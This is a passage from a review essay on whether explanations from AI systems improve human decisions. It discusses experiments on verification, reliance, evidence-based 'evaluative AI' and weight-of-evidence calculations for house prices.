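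Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explanations, but the model's answer could also have caused it. They hid the final answer to encourage careful reading, yet someone who follows the reasoning to its last step can probably work it out. The study had no group that saw only the answer, and in Cohen and colleagues' puzzles the answer accounted for all the improvement. Each volunteer also saw every question twice, which may have helped.

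Other studies measure only how people feel. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of the kind that SHAP and similar methods produce, with and without a language model's description of what the chart meant. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01, both on five-point scales. The gains appeared in all seven scenarios, which ranged from credit risk to bicycle rental.

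The experiment did not test whether participants understood the charts or made better decisions, so the extra trust could have been appropriate or misplaced. Some of it may have had little to do with understanding, because the researchers had instructed the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. In one description, participants read that heat maps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives even someone who cannot read the chart a reason to trust the system.

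### Whether the answer is easy to check

Fok and Weld account for this uneven record by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, and people usually cannot tell from that whether the answer is right.

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can make the answer easy to check in one task but not in another. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that says so. The reader can check the answer in seconds. But suppose the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the review later calls the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to discover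 that, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

Fok and Weld classified earlier experiments covering 29 tasks. In 24 of these, they judged that the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of the 24, people working with the AI did not outperform both the people alone and the AI alone, and in the other three they did just as well without the explanations. In the remaining five tasks, which included the mazes with highlighted paths, the explanations did allow verification, and people working with the AI outperformed both. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after they knew the results, so their classification suggests that explanations help when they allow verification, but does little to test it.

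They also point out that verification is often partial. If a highlighted path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may still be another way to the exit. Similarly, a bad reason for an answer does not prove the answer wrong. A person who notices the bad reason may reject a right answer, and in any case has to solve the problem from scratch.

On this account, whether an explanation is faithful matters little for a single decision. A mathematician could check every line of a model's proof even if the model might have found it in a different way from how it wrote it out. A complete list of the model's weights would be faithful but wouldn't help anyone check its answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can do, find its faults or judge whether it will work in new conditions. Someone who wants to know whether a drone can handle tomorrow's mission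 still needs a faithful explanation, because there is no answer to check yet.

Several of the 2026 results fit the idea that explanations help when readers can use them to check an answer. Marusich and colleagues' explanations did not improve predictions of whether a student would pass a class, which no explanation can prove in advance. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader has to translate it back into shapes, as Cohen and colleagues also note. But they did not measure how long checking took, and the models also differed.

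The factory inspectors' results fit this pattern too. Heat maps have done poorly in other experiments, but an inspector who sees a bright patch on the heat map of a circuit board can check that spot for a missing or crooked part. Truss and colleagues cite the inspector study, by Senoner and colleagues, as one of the few to test explanations with experts doing real work.

Palod and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account, because reasoning traces helped participants somewhat even though they mostly could not check the answers. Fok and Weld can reply that verification is a matter of degree, and that someone who cannot solve a physics problem may still notice an arithmetic mistake. This reply is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute unless researchers measure, before seeing the results, how easily people can check each explanation.

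In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking sites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Checking was easy for everyone, because participants could open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read a justification of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

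Participants accepted 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to either figure, although people in both explanation groups rated the explanations as more helpful than the bare score. People without an explanation opened every document 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. So explanations seem to have partly replaced reading the evidence without changing how well people judged the verdicts.

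Some 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked on links to sources. The convenience of the documents probably contributed to this difference, which supports the idea that people check when checking is easy. But because every group had the documents, the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved people's judgement. Participants could also choose to do more research, so they could reject a wrong verdict without finding the right one.

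Participants did not always weigh the evidence well. With the source names removed, some guessed how reliable a document was from its style and gave more credit to documents with statistics. Participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, which suggests that the people who most need to check the AI may be the least likely to do so.

Even if people could check an AI's advice perfectly, some of their decisions to rely on it would look wrong afterwards. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records, both of whom an AI expects to repay. One repays and the other does not. By the usual measures, a bank employee who follows the AI relies on it correctly in the first case and too much in the second, though nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether people follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they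 are, and follow their own judgement otherwise. When outcomes depend partly on chance, as exam results do, people can score well on error recovery through lucky guesses as well as good judgement.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller criticises systems that recommend an answer and then defend it. He proposes "evaluative AI", which shows people the evidence for and against each option they are considering and leaves the choice to them. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could see the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then review the evidence for influenza in the same way. This is meant to keep people from fixating on the AI's first suggestion.

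Miller thinks existing methods are still useful, because contrastive explanations, scores for individual facts and similar past cases can all serve as evidence. He also accepts that recommendations may still be best when an organisation must make a great many decisions.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. The software calculated how strongly each fact supported each option, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

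weight = log [*P*(fact | option) ÷ *P*(fact | any other option)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 20% of the others. Good construction then has a weight of ln(0.60 ÷ 0.20), or 1.1, in favour of a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses and 30% of the others are in a poor location, a poor location has a weight of −1.1, and the two weights cancel out. Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent, which is often untrue of houses, since newer ones may also be better built. A person can correct for this, or ignore a fact that seems irrelevant, but the software cannot.

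The experiment had 302 participants in three groups. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the recommendation, and was not told which price the evidence concerned. The third saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation. Each person judged 12 houses, and the AI was right about six of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Brier score |
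|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for a hidden recommendation | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for every option | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched the outcome, and lower is better. Someone who gives an option 70% scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the option is right and 0.7², or 0.49, if it is wrong. People who saw the evidence for every option had significantly better scores than the other two groups, and took no longer. They also distinguished better between the AI's right and wrong answers, with a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 8 for those who saw a recommendation.

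Hiding the recommendation alone did not help. People who saw evidence without knowing which price it supported tended to ignore it and relied on the facts about the house. People had made better decisions in the nutrition study that withheld the AI's recommendation, but Le and colleagues suggest that the explanations in that study pointed more directly to the answer.

The benefit of showing all the evidence depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with showing a recommendation, it reduced agreement with the AI by 6.6 percentage points when the AI was right and by 20.6 points when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same and everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one, the gains and losses would balance when the AI was right about 76% of the time. With a more accurate AI, people would do better with the recommendation. In practice, the break-even accuracy would be lower,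 because people who reject a wrong answer do not always find the right one.

Evidence can also mislead as badly as a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one, but the true price was high. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium. The evidence came from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so hiding the recommendation did not remove the model's mistake.

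A later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), found no gain in performance. In it, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text. They worked alone, with a recommendation, with a recommendation and an explanation, with a recommendation and a tool for exploring other interpretations, or with evidence but no recommendation. The researchers measured how well people could tell texts with the theme from texts without it and, separately, how inclined they were to say the theme was present.

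The paper found that people performed similarly with the different designs, but the designs biased their decisions differently. Two people can be equally accurate even though one misses themes and the other sees themes that are not there. In medicine, the first kind of mistake could mean missed cancers and the second could mean unnecessary biopsies. A hospital that compared designs only by overall accuracy would not notice which kind its doctors were making.

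Weighing evidence also takes effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. It says evaluative AI better suits experts in fields such as medicine and law, where the stakes are high and there is time to explore the options. Le and colleagues tested laypeople estimating house prices, and caution that experts would probably use such a tool differently. In earlier studies they cite, radiologists who had made their own judgement first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate.
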